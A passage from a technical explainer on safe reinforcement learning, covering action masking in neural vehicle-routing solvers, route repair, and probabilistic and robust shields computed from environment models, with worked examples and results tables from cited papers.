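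That long search was unnecessary, because an exact mask for this problem is easy to compute. Li and colleagues themselves cite a result by Rakke and colleagues (2012) that a valid voyage exists if and only if the vessel can visit the ports in order of increasing load limit. The reason is that if a port with a high limit comes just before one with a low limit, swapping them never causes a violation. The same test works partway through a voyage if it starts from the cargo already on board. So the program could sort the remaining ports for each candidate and know at once whether the candidate leads to a dead end. With the approximate masks, preventative masking failed on 21.65% of the hard 100-port problems and LMask on 0.26%. An exact mask would have left no failures. (Sorting does not solve the van's problem, because travel times depend on the order of the stops.)

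Backtracking also requires that the agent can undo its choices. The program can return to the depot because the van has not left yet. A drone can't back out of a dead end it has already flown into, so it can backtrack only while planning the flight in a simulator. Errors in the simulator can then make the plan unsafe.

### Repairing a finished route

A planner can also let the solver finish an invalid route and then repair it. If the solver proposes v1, v3, v2, the van is half an hour late at v2, and swapping the last two customers fixes the route. In their 2024 paper, Bi and colleagues passed their neural solver's routes to LKH-3, a conventional solver that improves a route by repeated small changes. With a limit of 100 trials per problem, LKH-3 alone failed on 53.11% of hard 100-stop problems. Starting from the neural solver's routes, it failed on 0.21% in the same total time.

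Construct-and-Refine, the method in the 2026 paper by Bi and colleagues, uses neural networks both to build routes and to refine them. The building part produces several routes, and its training penalizes the amount of lateness and the number of late stops. The refining part then changes these routes step by step, for instance by cutting up to four connections and rejoining the pieces differently. It may pass through invalid routes on the way to a valid one, and the program keeps the best valid route it finds. Successful repairs also serve as training examples for the building part.

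The table gives the percentage of hard problems for which each method found no valid route. The two refinement rows use ten repair steps. The 100-stop problems had wider windows than those in the 2024 paper, so the figures in that column are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Method | 50 stops | 100 stops | Time for 10,000 problems with 50 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, no penalties | 100 | 100 | 4 seconds |
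| POMO with penalties | 37.27 | 38.22 | 4 seconds |
| Penalties and preventative mask | 2.67 | 6.96 | 7 seconds |
| Refinement, no preventative mask | 0.01 | 2.77 | 27 seconds |
| Refinement with preventative mask | 0.01 | 0.03 | 29 seconds |

With 20 repair steps, the version with the mask failed on 0.00% of the 50-stop problems, after rounding. LKH-3 with 10,000 trials per problem took seven hours and failed on 0.12%. The mask was still needed with refinement on the 100-stop problems, where the failure rate was about 90 times higher without it.

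All these neural solvers make eight attempts at each problem, using rotated and mirrored versions of the map, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt produces a valid route. In the 2024 tests, preventative masking failed on 2.67% of the hard 50-stop problems, but 5.54% of its individual routes were invalid. The lower figure applies to a planner that can discard bad routes. An agent that carries out each action as soon as it chooses it gets only one attempt, so the higher figure is closer to its risk.

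The solver and the repair network also had to be trained together. When Bi and colleagues trained a repair network separately for a finished solver with preventative masking, failures on the 50-stop problems fell only from 2.67% to 2.59%. In the shift test, training both together on loose windows led to failures on 3.52% of problems with tight windows, compared with 31.37% for preventative masking alone.

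Repair may fail, but a failure is easy to detect. The program can check a complete route just by adding up the travel and waiting times, which is far easier than deciding whether a partial route is a dead end. It can then send the few failures to a slower solver or a human dispatcher before any van leaves.

### A mask that made the routes worse

A mask that is easy to compute can still do harm. Bi and colleagues compared solvers with and without a mask on two problems in which several routes share the customers, so dead ends are not the main difficulty. The simple problem required only that each customer be visited once and that no vehicle exceed its capacity. The other added pickups alongside deliveries, a limit on the duration of each route, and time windows. The table shows how much longer the routes were than those of a strong conventional solver.

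| Problem | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity only, 50 stops | 0.857% | 0.921% |
| Many constraints, 50 stops | 9.169% | 2.310% |
| Many constraints, 100 stops | 7.004% | −1.645% |

Removing the mask made routes slightly longer in the simple problem but much shorter in the problem with many constraints, where the mask had hidden more than 60% of the stops. With 100 stops, the routes in the second problem were even shorter than the conventional solver's.

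The final step of the experiment suggests that the mask had not ruled out the best routes, unlike the ban on idle machines in the job shop. The "without mask" solver lacked only the mask for these constraints and still could not visit a customer twice. About 2.6% of its routes were invalid, so the program rebuilt the final routes with the full mask on. If the mask had excluded the good routes, it would have excluded them again at this stage.

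The final masking lengthened Construct-and-Refine's routes only slightly. In one version with 50 stops, they were 1.682% longer than the conventional solver's before rebuilding and 2.114% longer afterwards. The routes from the solver that had trained with the mask were 9.169% longer, so most of the harm from masking must have come from training.

Bi and colleagues think the mask left the solver too little room to explore. The masked solver's training loss levelled off after about 2,000 rounds, while the unmasked solver learned more slowly and ended with better routes. This fits their explanation, but the penalties used to train the unmasked solver could also account for the result. They gave it information about how badly each route broke the constraints, which the masked solver never received because all its routes were valid. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

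A mask can be too restrictive for learning even if every action it blocks is infeasible. If there is a large gap between masked and unmasked training, a designer can try training without the mask and switching it on for the final routes. The late deliveries this causes during training do no harm in a simulator.

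## Computing a mask from a model of the environment

The look-ahead checks in vehicle routing examine one or two stops at a time. A shield instead rules out dead ends before the agent starts. Software works backwards through a model of the environment from the states the agent must never enter, and records which actions are safe in each of the other states, so the agent only has to look them up.

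### Absolute safety

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their 2017 shield to rule out harm altogether. The designer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at every moment, and supplies a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. This model contains no probabilities. It lists what can happen, and the software assumes that the environment will always choose the worst response for the agent. Könighofer and colleagues describe the computation, which amounts to four steps:

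1. Mark every state that breaks the requirement.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, permit the actions that lead to another unmarked state however the environment responds.

The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the model.

The water tank from earlier shows how a shield's limits are computed. The tank must never run dry, its valve must keep each setting for three seconds, and up to 1 litre a second may flow out. Step 1 marks a level of 0. Step 2 marks a level of 1 with one second of the closed period left, because the valve can't open yet and the last litre may drain. The next pass marks a level of 2 with two seconds left. Closing the valve at 3 litres can lead to that state, so the shield forbids it, and the valve must stay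 open until the tank holds 4. The same reasoning at the top of the tank gives the 93-litre limit. The complete game has 602 states, and the software produced the shield in under a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the environment does only what the model allows, an agent using such a shield never breaks the requirement and always has at least one permitted action, so the mask has closure. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the environment could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next. The mask therefore has no false allows or false blocks relative to the model, but it may still have false blocks on the real tank. If the real outflow never reaches a full litre a second, closing the valve at 3 litres may be harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the model doesn't rule out a violation.

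The drawback is that the shield treats a one-in-a-million gust of wind as certain. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tried an absolute shield on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, and the shield permitted only 2% of the choices of an agent trained for reward alone. In other environments, harm can be unavoidable from the start in the worst case, and then no absolute shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement, if possible.

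### Putting a number on risk

Lowering the requirement usually means accepting a small probability of harm. The model then needs probabilities, and the mask depends on how likely an action is to lead to harm if the agent is as careful as possible afterwards, rather than on whether it can lead to harm at all.

The designer first writes the safety model as a Markov decision process, leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, which can make the model much smaller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), the model for one Pac-Man maze keeps the positions of the player and the ghosts but omits which dots the player has eaten. This reduces it from about 10^50 states to about 10^12.

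Next comes the requirement, for instance that the agent should not reach an unsafe state within h steps. Let V(s,k) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe. For any other state, V(s,0) = 0 and

V(s,k) = min over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′,k−1)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The software starts with k = 0 and works upwards. The risk of an action, as Pranger and Könighofer define it for TempestPy, is then

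risk(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′,h−1)

and the mask is m(s,a) = 1 if risk(s,a) ≤ δ, where δ is the risk threshold.

Suppose a drone flying north reaches open air with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the wind pushes it into a narrow courtyard, where even the best manoeuvre ends in a crash 30% of the time. If open air carries no risk, the risk of flying north is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits it.

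For the grid worlds that come with it, TempestPy writes the model automatically and needs no separate state map, so the user supplies only the property and the threshold. For any other environment, the user also has to supply a state map and describe the environment in the modelling language PRISM. The software calculates the risks once, before training, and stores them.

The designer must also choose h, the number of steps the property covers. Over an unlimited time, even a very unlikely accident will eventually happen, so a shield with no time limit can become almost as strict as an absolute one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. A shorter horizon takes less computation but misses slower dangers. Jansen and colleagues tested a shield in Pac-Man that looked ten steps ahead. In a small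 maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7% with three ghosts and stayed at zero with four. Ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, the same kind of dead end that the van's one-stop check missed.

The arithmetic can also introduce false allows. The usual method, value iteration, calculates V over more and more steps. If the property has no time limit, the program has to stop at some point, and its values will still be too low. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that a safety guarantee needs an upper bound on risk instead. Some algorithms compute one, and TempestPy uses methods with guaranteed accuracy by default.

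### Small risks that add up

Even with a perfect model and exact arithmetic, the shield's permission for an action guarantees only that some way of continuing keeps the probability of harm within the next h steps at or below the threshold δ, but the agent need not continue that way.

Suppose an agent stands beside a safe exit. It can leave, or it can take an action that fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns it to the same state. The lowest achievable risk in this state is 0, because the agent can always leave. The risk of the other action is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 permits it. Each time the agent survives, the shield permits the action again. Over 20 uses, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

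Each of the 20 decisions was correct under the shield's rule, but each time the rule relied on the assumption that the agent would start acting carefully right afterwards.

A per-step threshold δ also limits the risk over the whole run. If at least one action passes at every step, the chance of failing on any single step is at most δ, so the chance of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. To keep the chance of failure over a 20-step mission below 5%, the designer could set δ to 0.0025. But that would block the risky action completely, even though using it once would stay within the 5% limit.

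Another repair that Jansen and colleagues mention is to judge each action assuming the agent will behave as dangerously as possible afterwards. This gives a real limit, but they warn that it may be too restrictive and leave the agent with no permitted action. In the example it would forbid even the first use, since an agent that repeats the action forever is certain to fail.

The designer wants to permit the action once and then forbid it, but a mask of the form m(s,a) can't do this because the state is the same each time. Könighofer and colleagues raise the problem with a four-step example in which a risky action fails with probability 0.1 and the limit for the whole run is also 0.1. The shield can permit the risky action at every step, since the agent could always be careful afterwards, or permit it only if the agent has not used it before. Under the first rule, an agent that takes the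 risk four times fails with probability 34%. The second rule keeps to the limit, but the shield has to remember whether the agent has already used the action.

### A theorem about two branches

Memory helps when the risks come one after another, but it doesn't solve the problem when they lie on different branches and the agent will visit only one. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that for this reason no shield can do everything a designer would like.

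Their example starts in a state with a single action, which leads to a left state or a right state with probability 0.5 each. Each of these two states has one safe action and one that is certain to cause harm. The overall probability of harm must not exceed 0.5.

| Policy | In the left state | In the right state | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful action | safe action | 0.5 | yes |
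| B | safe action | harmful action | 0.5 | yes |
| C | harmful action | harmful action | 1 | no |

Suppose the agent is in the left state and chooses the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with policy A, which is within the limit. If the shield permits it, the shield must block the harmful action in the right state, because otherwise policy C would exceed the limit. But that interferes with policy B, which is also within the limit. So any shield that keeps every policy within the limit must interfere with some policy that needed no correction. Heck and colleagues extend the example to every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

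The limit applies across all possible runs, but the shield has information about only one. To judge a choice in the left state, it would also need information about what the agent would have done in the right state. With a limit of zero, the shield can judge each choice separately, because any branch that can end in harm is unacceptable whatever happens elsewhere. This is why the absolute shield could be both safe and maximally permissive.

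The theorem applies to filters that must work with any policy and see only the history and the current choice. If training is over and the policy is fixed, an engineer can directly calculate the policy's total probability of harm in the model. Policies A and B would pass this check and C would fail it.

### Guessing about the branch not taken

Since a shield can't see the other branches, it has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues built shields on several different assumptions.

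Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. After each choice it updates a total:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(history up to step k) × (risk of the choice at step k − lowest achievable risk at step k)

The optimistic shield permits the agent's choices until this total would exceed the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. In the two-branch example, the harmful action on the left adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is just within the limit. The same holds on the right, so the shield permits policy C. It never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it can permit one that exceeds it.

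The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every other branch. It blocks all but the safest actions until the agent's record shows that its policy must be within the limit. This keeps every policy safe, but in the two-branch example it forbids the harmful action on both branches.

Other shields fall between these two and divide the allowance in advance. One permits the harmful action on the left and forbids it on the right, and another does the reverse. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, because they cannot permit any further policy without breaking the limit. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, so somebody has to decide which branch gets the allowance.

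Their software makes this decision from a log of choices the agent has tried to make, each stored with the history that led to it. It starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. For each choice in the log, it calculates the highest probability of harm that could result if the shield permitted that choice too. If that probability is within the limit, the choice becomes permitted. The order matters because permitting useless choices early in the log can leave too little room under the limit for useful ones later.

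The software can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it may add new permissions only between runs. Adding them during a run can be unsafe even if every version of the shield is safe by itself. In the two-branch example, each run would get permission for the harmful action on whichever branch it took. The shield would then allow Policy C on either branch, and the probability of harm would be 1.

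### Measured results

Heck and colleagues compared these shields in four simulated environments, with agents that ignored safety, agents that preferred safe choices and agents that acted at random. The table gives four of the results. In each cell, the first figure is the probability of harm and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The "fixed margin" shield permits any action whose risk is close enough to that of the safest available action.

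| Environment and agent | Limit | No shield | Absolute | Fixed margin | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, random | 5% | 73% | 0% / 12% | 0% / 12% | 73% / 100% | 0% / 12% | 5% / 14% |
| Power management, reward only | 5% | 48% | 0% / 77% | 48% / 100% | 16% / 100% | 0% / 77% | 5% / 85% |
| Drone delivery, reward only | 5% | 24% | 0% / 21% | 0.1% / 21% | 23% / 81% | 0% / 21% | 5% / 26% |
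| Larger drone delivery, reward only | 20% | 91% | 0% / 16% | 14% / 92% | 59% / 97% | 0% / 16% | 20% / 74% |

The power-management agent has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The fixed-margin shield permitted every action the agent took because no single one was risky enough to block, but the total risk still came to 48%, almost ten times the limit. This is the same failure as in the exit example, in a more realistic setting.

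In the corridor, the optimistic shield permitted all of the random agent's choices, and the probability of harm was as high as with no shield. This happened because the formula multiplies each risk by the probability of the history that led to it. An agent that acts at random has so many possible histories that each one is very unlikely, so the total for any one run stays small even though most runs end in harm.

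The pessimistic shield was safe but did no better than the absolute one. Only the shields built from experience stayed within the limit while making real use of it. In the larger drone environment, however, the fixed-margin shield was more permissive than they were, allowing 92% of choices, and happened to stay below 20%. A designer who can calculate the result for a particular agent might reasonably prefer it there, but the calculation would not hold for an agent that is still learning.

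The shields built from logs used a million steps of each agent's behaviour, though their permissiveness was usually close to its final level after about 40,000 steps. The version built during operation needed no data in advance and was generally only slightly stricter. Both versions handled at least 700 decisions a second, including simulation time, in models of up to 87,000 states.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

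Another way to respect a limit on the whole run is to make the agent say how it plans to spend its allowance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a number to the state, which they call the safety level. It is the highest probability of harm that the agent may still incur from that point on. With each action, the agent also chooses a safety level for every state that might come next. These levels have to meet two conditions:

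- Their average, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current level.
- No level may be lower than the lowest achievable risk in that state.

In the exit example with a limit of 0.05, the agent starts with a level of 0.05. If it takes the risky action, the failure state needs a level of 1, because harm there is certain. This uses up 0.05 × 1, so the level after a success must be 0. The agent can then no longer take the risky action and can only leave. In the two-branch example, the agent must assign its levels before it knows which way it will go. It can choose 1 for the left and 0 for the right, or the reverse, but not 1 for both.

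Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys these rules stays within the limit. They also show that the best policy under the rules is almost as good as the best safe policy overall, and that the gap shrinks as the estimates of the lowest achievable risk improve. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because their shield has access to the agent's commitments on the branches it will not visit, and an ordinary filter doesn't. The method makes learning harder, and it can't be added to a finished agent that doesn't use safety levels.

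The guarantee still depends on a model with the right probabilities. Some recent methods try to avoid needing a complete model by learning the risks. *ProSh* (2025) also gives the agent a risk budget, but it uses a learned estimate of the risk instead of a calculated one, and the guarantee is only as good as that estimate. Its theoretical results cover only environments without chance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) start from shields that look only one or a few steps ahead. They train a network to estimate the probability that a whole course of action, such as driving to the next junction, will finish safely. Training became considerably safer in their navigation tests, but a trained estimate is weaker evidence than a calculation from a correct model.

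### When no action passes

A shield with a risk threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action, even if its model is perfect, whereas an absolute shield always leaves at least one. In the drone example, flying north had a risk of 0.03, so the shield correctly permitted it under a threshold of 0.05. But one time in ten the drone ends up in the courtyard, where every action has a risk of at least 0.3, so the mask is empty. In vehicle routing, an empty mask showed that an earlier entry had been wrong, but here it can be the result of bad luck.

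TempestPy's pre-shield then permits the least risky action, or all of them if several tie. The threshold no longer holds, but the agent takes no avoidable risk. However, if harm within the horizon is certain whatever the agent does, every action has a risk of 1, so the shield permits them all. It then treats an action that crashes the drone at once the same as one that keeps it in the air for another ten steps, during which help might arrive. If some accidents are worse than others, the designer needs a second criterion for breaking ties.

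Jansen and colleagues avoid empty masks by using a relative threshold everywhere. Their shield permits action a if

δ · risk(s,a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

Here δ has a different meaning. A value of 1 permits only the safest actions, and a value of 0 permits everything. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, and the agent keeps some freedom in dangerous places. However, the rule allows the least extra risk when the safest action is least risky. The shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.003 if the safest has a risk of 0.001, but permits one with a risk of 0.8 if the safest has a risk of 0.4. If a riskless action exists, it blocks every action with any risk. In the tests by Heck and colleagues, where complete safety was always achievable, this shield behaved exactly like the absolute one.

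Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices under their shield may lead to harm with high probability. They suggest relaxing δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. This can free an agent that the shield has blocked needlessly, but it also loosens the shield for an agent that is stuck because the only way forward is dangerous.

The remaining option is to hand control to a backup, such as a program that brakes or lands. But the risk formula assumes that the agent will continue in the safest way the model allows, which may involve a complicated series of manoeuvres. If the backup can only land, and landing in the courtyard fails half the time, the true risk of flying north is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, not 0.03. A designer who relies on a backup should therefore calculate V for that backup instead of for the best possible policy. The mask will permit fewer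 actions, but the system will be able to achieve the calculated risk.

The same care applies to a post-shield whose fallback is a fixed action. The formula for TempestPy's post-shield doesn't test the replacement against the threshold. Braking, for example, may be safest in a car park but dangerous on a motorway. Unless the designer has checked the replacement in every state where it might be used, the shield can replace an acceptable action with a worse one.

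Shields that limit the risk of a whole run can avoid this problem. The shields that Heck and colleagues build from logs always permit the safest actions, and fall back on them whenever they block another action. The proof already covers these fallbacks, so they don't weaken the guarantee.

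## When the model behind the shield is wrong

Software computes a shield from a model of the environment, and that model can be wrong in several ways. Suppose a drone's model gives a 5% chance that the wind will push it sideways. If the true chance is 15%, the model has a wrong probability. If the wind can also carry the drone over a wall that the model treats as impassable, the model lacks a transition. If 5% was correct until a new tower changed the wind, one of the model's assumptions no longer holds. These errors need different remedies. More trials will correct the wrong probability, but they may never reveal the missing transition, and trials from before the tower went up make the outdated figure look more certain than it is.

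### Counting failures

In practice, someone usually has to estimate the probabilities in a safety model, and the obvious way is to try each action and count.

Suppose an action truly fails 25% of the time and the shield's limit is 20%. An engineer tries the action 20 times and enters the observed failure rate in the model. The shield will permit the action if it failed four times or fewer, and the probability of that is

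Σ C(20,k) · 0.25^k · 0.75^(20−k), for k = 0 to 4, = 0.41

The shield wrongly allows the action 41% of the time, even though the engineer counted correctly. With 100 trials, it still does so 15% of the time. The shield can also wrongly block an action. One that truly fails 15% of the time should pass, but after 20 trials the shield blocks it 17% of the time.

Rare failures cause more trouble. An action that crashes the drone 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 20 trials without a crash. If it does, the estimated model assigns zero probability to a crash.

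### Using an interval instead

A safer method is to calculate a range that very probably contains the true rate. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin to add to and subtract from the estimate:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Here N is the number of trials and δ is the largest acceptable chance that the range misses the true rate. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01. If an action failed in 10 of 100 trials, the margin is 0.16 and the true rate could be as high as 26%, so a shield with a limit of 20% should block the action. If it failed in 1,000 of 10,000 trials, the observed rate is still 10%, but the margin is 0.016 and the upper end is 12%, so the shield can allow it.

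A shield that uses the worst values in the intervals is called robust. In the notation used earlier for risk, it calculates

risk(s,a) = max over P of Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′,h−1)

where P ranges over all probabilities that fit the intervals, and V is also a worst-case value. An optimistic shield takes the minimum over P instead. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%. With a limit of 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one permits it. (The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues is optimistic about branches not taken, not about probabilities.)

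The guarantee requires the intervals for all of the model's probabilities to be right at once. The usual solution is to divide δ by the number of uncertain transitions. Estimating a single transition's probability to within 0.1 at 99% confidence takes about 265 trials. In a model with 10,000 uncertain transitions, each one takes about 725. The increase for each action is modest, but every action in every state needs its own trials.

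The choice of formula also matters. The table applies five methods to the same 10 failures in 100 trials.

| Method | Failure rate the shield would use | Decision at a limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10% | permit |
| Smoothed estimate, with 9 imaginary trials added for each of two outcomes | 16% | permit |
| Linearly updating interval, upper end | 18% | permit |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, upper end | 20.2% | block |
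| Hoeffding interval, upper end | 26% | block |

The linearly updating interval starts as nearly the full range from 0 to 1 and moves towards the data, giving the starting range the weight of 10 trials. It needs less data than Hoeffding's formula or Clopper–Pearson, but only those two guarantee the stated confidence. Clopper–Pearson uses the exact binomial distribution, so it gives a tighter limit than Hoeffding's more general formula.

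### Three ways to get the data

Three papers from 2026 build shields on such intervals, each using data from a different source. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues sample every action in every state of a simulator before training begins. Galesloot and colleagues use a fixed log of an existing policy's behaviour, and Brorholt and colleagues collect data while the agent trains. All three methods require the unsafe states to be known, and each relies on further assumptions.

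| Paper | Source of data | What the designer must know | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | simulator | the possible transitions, or a minimum probability for each | the simulator matches the environment |
| Galesloot and colleagues | log of past runs | the possible transitions | every state has an action that passes |
| Brorholt and colleagues | the agent's own training | the possible transitions | the environment does not change |

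The simulator study combines worst-case probabilities with the risk budget that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues introduced in 2025. By its theorems, every policy the shield allows is safe for all probabilities in the intervals, and the best policy it allows performs almost as well as the best policy that is safe in this sense. The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state.

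Shields that used the observed rates often earned high returns, but at small and moderate sample sizes they frequently missed the required safety level. The robust shields met that level whenever they could be built. They earned less when there were few samples, but their returns approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples increased. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, no robust shield could be built from small samples, because the worst-case risk was over the limit from the start.

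Each safety figure in these plots comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. That is enough to detect a shield that often fails, but not to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. For low rates, the evidence is the theorem, which depends on its assumptions. One that is easy to overlook is that the simulator is accurate. The samples come from the simulator, so if the simulated wind is too weak, 20,000 samples will give a precise but incorrect estimate of the wind.

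Galesloot and colleagues study an agent that learns only from a log and can't run new trials. They add their shield to existing methods that improve on a baseline policy and fall back on that policy for actions that are rare in the log. Those methods assume the baseline is safe, but the shield removes that assumption by filtering the baseline too.

Each experiment was run 1,000 times on four tasks, the largest of which was a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. With little data, the shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones, and in Pac-Man the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run. On Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies also missed the goal, and they sometimes fell in. The paper uses returns to measure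 safety, since only unsafe states carry a negative reward. A positive average return is therefore encouraging but does not rule out accidents.

On some tasks, the shielded baseline got worse as the log grew. The limit stayed the same while the intervals narrowed, so more actions passed. For example, suppose an action fails 15% of the time and the shield's limit is 20%. After 100 trials, the upper end of the action's interval is 31%, so the shield blocks it. After 10,000 trials, the upper end is 17%, and the shield lets it through. If 20% was too lenient from the start, the mistake was hard to notice while the intervals were wide. A designer should therefore choose the limit as if the probabilities were already known, and not tune it on a small dataset.

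### The trials a cautious shield prevents

A robust shield can also stop an agent from collecting the data it needs during training. If nobody has tried an action, its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the shield blocks it, the agent never tries it, and the interval never narrows. With Hoeffding's formula and 99% confidence, an action needs at least 67 trials without a failure before the upper bound on its failure rate falls below a limit of 20%. The shield prevents these trials even if the action is perfectly safe, but allowing them would lead to about 17 failures if the action fails 25% of the time.

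Brorholt and colleagues point out that the shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one that is merely unfamiliar. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield on a random 5% of steps and pick from all actions with equal probability. A 100-step episode has a 99% chance of including at least one such step. When they applied the shield to the random steps too, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made no significant difference to returns on some tasks, but on two of the five it kept the agent from finding better routes.

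The study tested 21 configurations with 100 runs each. By default, the software recalculated the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes, with a limit of 5% over the next 100 steps. The table shows the final policies on the gravity task, in which an agent earns rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well that can drag it in.

| Shield | Return | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
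| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust, with linearly updating intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The robust shield was about as safe as the one with perfect information, but the agent earned less than half as much reward because the robust shield, built without the probabilities, made more false blocks.

In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, however, robust shields did not reliably give the safest policies, despite their caution. Once the agent had found a passable route, it had plenty of data about that route, so the intervals for it were narrow. Other routes had wide intervals and so looked worse, even if they were safer. In most of these states no action met the limit, so the shield fell back to permitting only the actions closest to the safest, which kept the agent on the familiar route. Optimistic shields left the agent free to explore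 unless experience had shown an action to be dangerous.

The shields based on point estimates behaved quite differently from those in the simulator study. On a task where an ant has to get past a predator, the agent almost never left the area around its starting point, probably because the smoothing added nine imaginary trials for every possible outcome. If an action can end in safety or a crash, the agent would need 162 real trials without a crash before the estimated crash probability fell to 5%. A shield based on point estimates can therefore permit too much or too little, depending on what the formula assumes before any data arrive.

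Brorholt and colleagues found no interval for updating the shield that was best on every task. On the ant task, updating every 250 episodes gave an average return of −10.74 and an unsafe rate of 9.7%, compared with 5.27 and 4.5% when updating every 1,000. Each update changes which actions the agent can use, so part of what it has learned no longer applies. On the task with scattered sinkholes, however, the more frequent updates gave higher returns.

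### Transitions missing from the model

The methods in all three papers can start from a list of possible transitions. If the list omits a transition, that transition's probability in the model is exactly zero, and intervals around the other probabilities do not change that. A robust shield guards against the worst combination of listed outcomes, but the worst real outcome may not be on the list.

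Sampling can't prove that a transition is absent. After 1,000 flights in which the wind never carried the drone over the wall, the Clopper–Pearson formula at 99% confidence still allows a probability of up to 0.5%. For cases where we don't know which transitions are possible, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore offer the option of assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the drone has always ended up in the same cell, 104 flights are enough to rule out another outcome with a probability of 5% or more, and 528 are enough for 1% or more. But if a gust carries the drone over the wall once in 1,000 flights, both minimums are too high, and the shield may leave the gust out.

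Software can also learn the model's structure. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) repeatedly infer a model from recorded runs, compute a shield from it, and use that shield while the agent explores further. The model can gain a transition only after it has appeared in a run, so a crash that the shield should prevent may have to happen once before the model includes it.

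It is safer to include a doubtful transition in the list of possible transitions. If it turns out to be impossible, the shield will block some harmless actions until enough trials have narrowed the interval, but if the designer leaves it out and it is possible, the shield won't block actions to prevent it.

### Acting safely under several models

Instead of putting an interval around every probability, a designer can write down several complete models and let experience choose between them. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give each candidate model two tests. One determines which actions are safe if the model is true, and the other whether what has just happened is consistent with the model. The mask is then

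m(s,a) = 1 if a is safe in s under every model not yet refuted

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second and its brakes should slow it by 8 metres per second every second. One candidate model assumes the brakes work fully, so the car stops in 25 metres, and another assumes they work at half strength, so it needs 50. While the software keeps both models, the mask requires the car to brake 50 metres from an obstacle. If a brief touch of the brakes shows full strength, the software discards the second model and lets the car get closer before braking.

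The safety proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates, so no observation can rule it out. Since the mask permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining models, every permitted action is safe under the true model. The proof also assumes that each state has at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models, which becomes harder to satisfy as the designer adds candidates.

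This approach can reduce the drawback of caution described above. The agent can choose actions that would distinguish between two models, and it stays within the mask because it picks only from actions that are safe under both. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent will eventually eliminate all the wrong models if every state offers a safe action that exposes each of them. This is a strict condition. For example, if only an emergency stop on ice would reveal weak brakes, the agent may have no safe way to detect them.

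In a cruise-control test, an unknown factor changed the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no crashes, while an earlier single-model method by Fulton and Platzer had 204. The factor could change between episodes but not within one. This restriction matters because the algorithm never restores a discarded model. A car that had ruled out weak brakes on a dry road would have no model left for a wet road after the next bend. In a second test, with an intersection followed by a pedestrian crossing, the software restored all the candidate models at the start of each stage. This works if the designer knows where conditions are likely to change.

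### Proofs with unknown numbers

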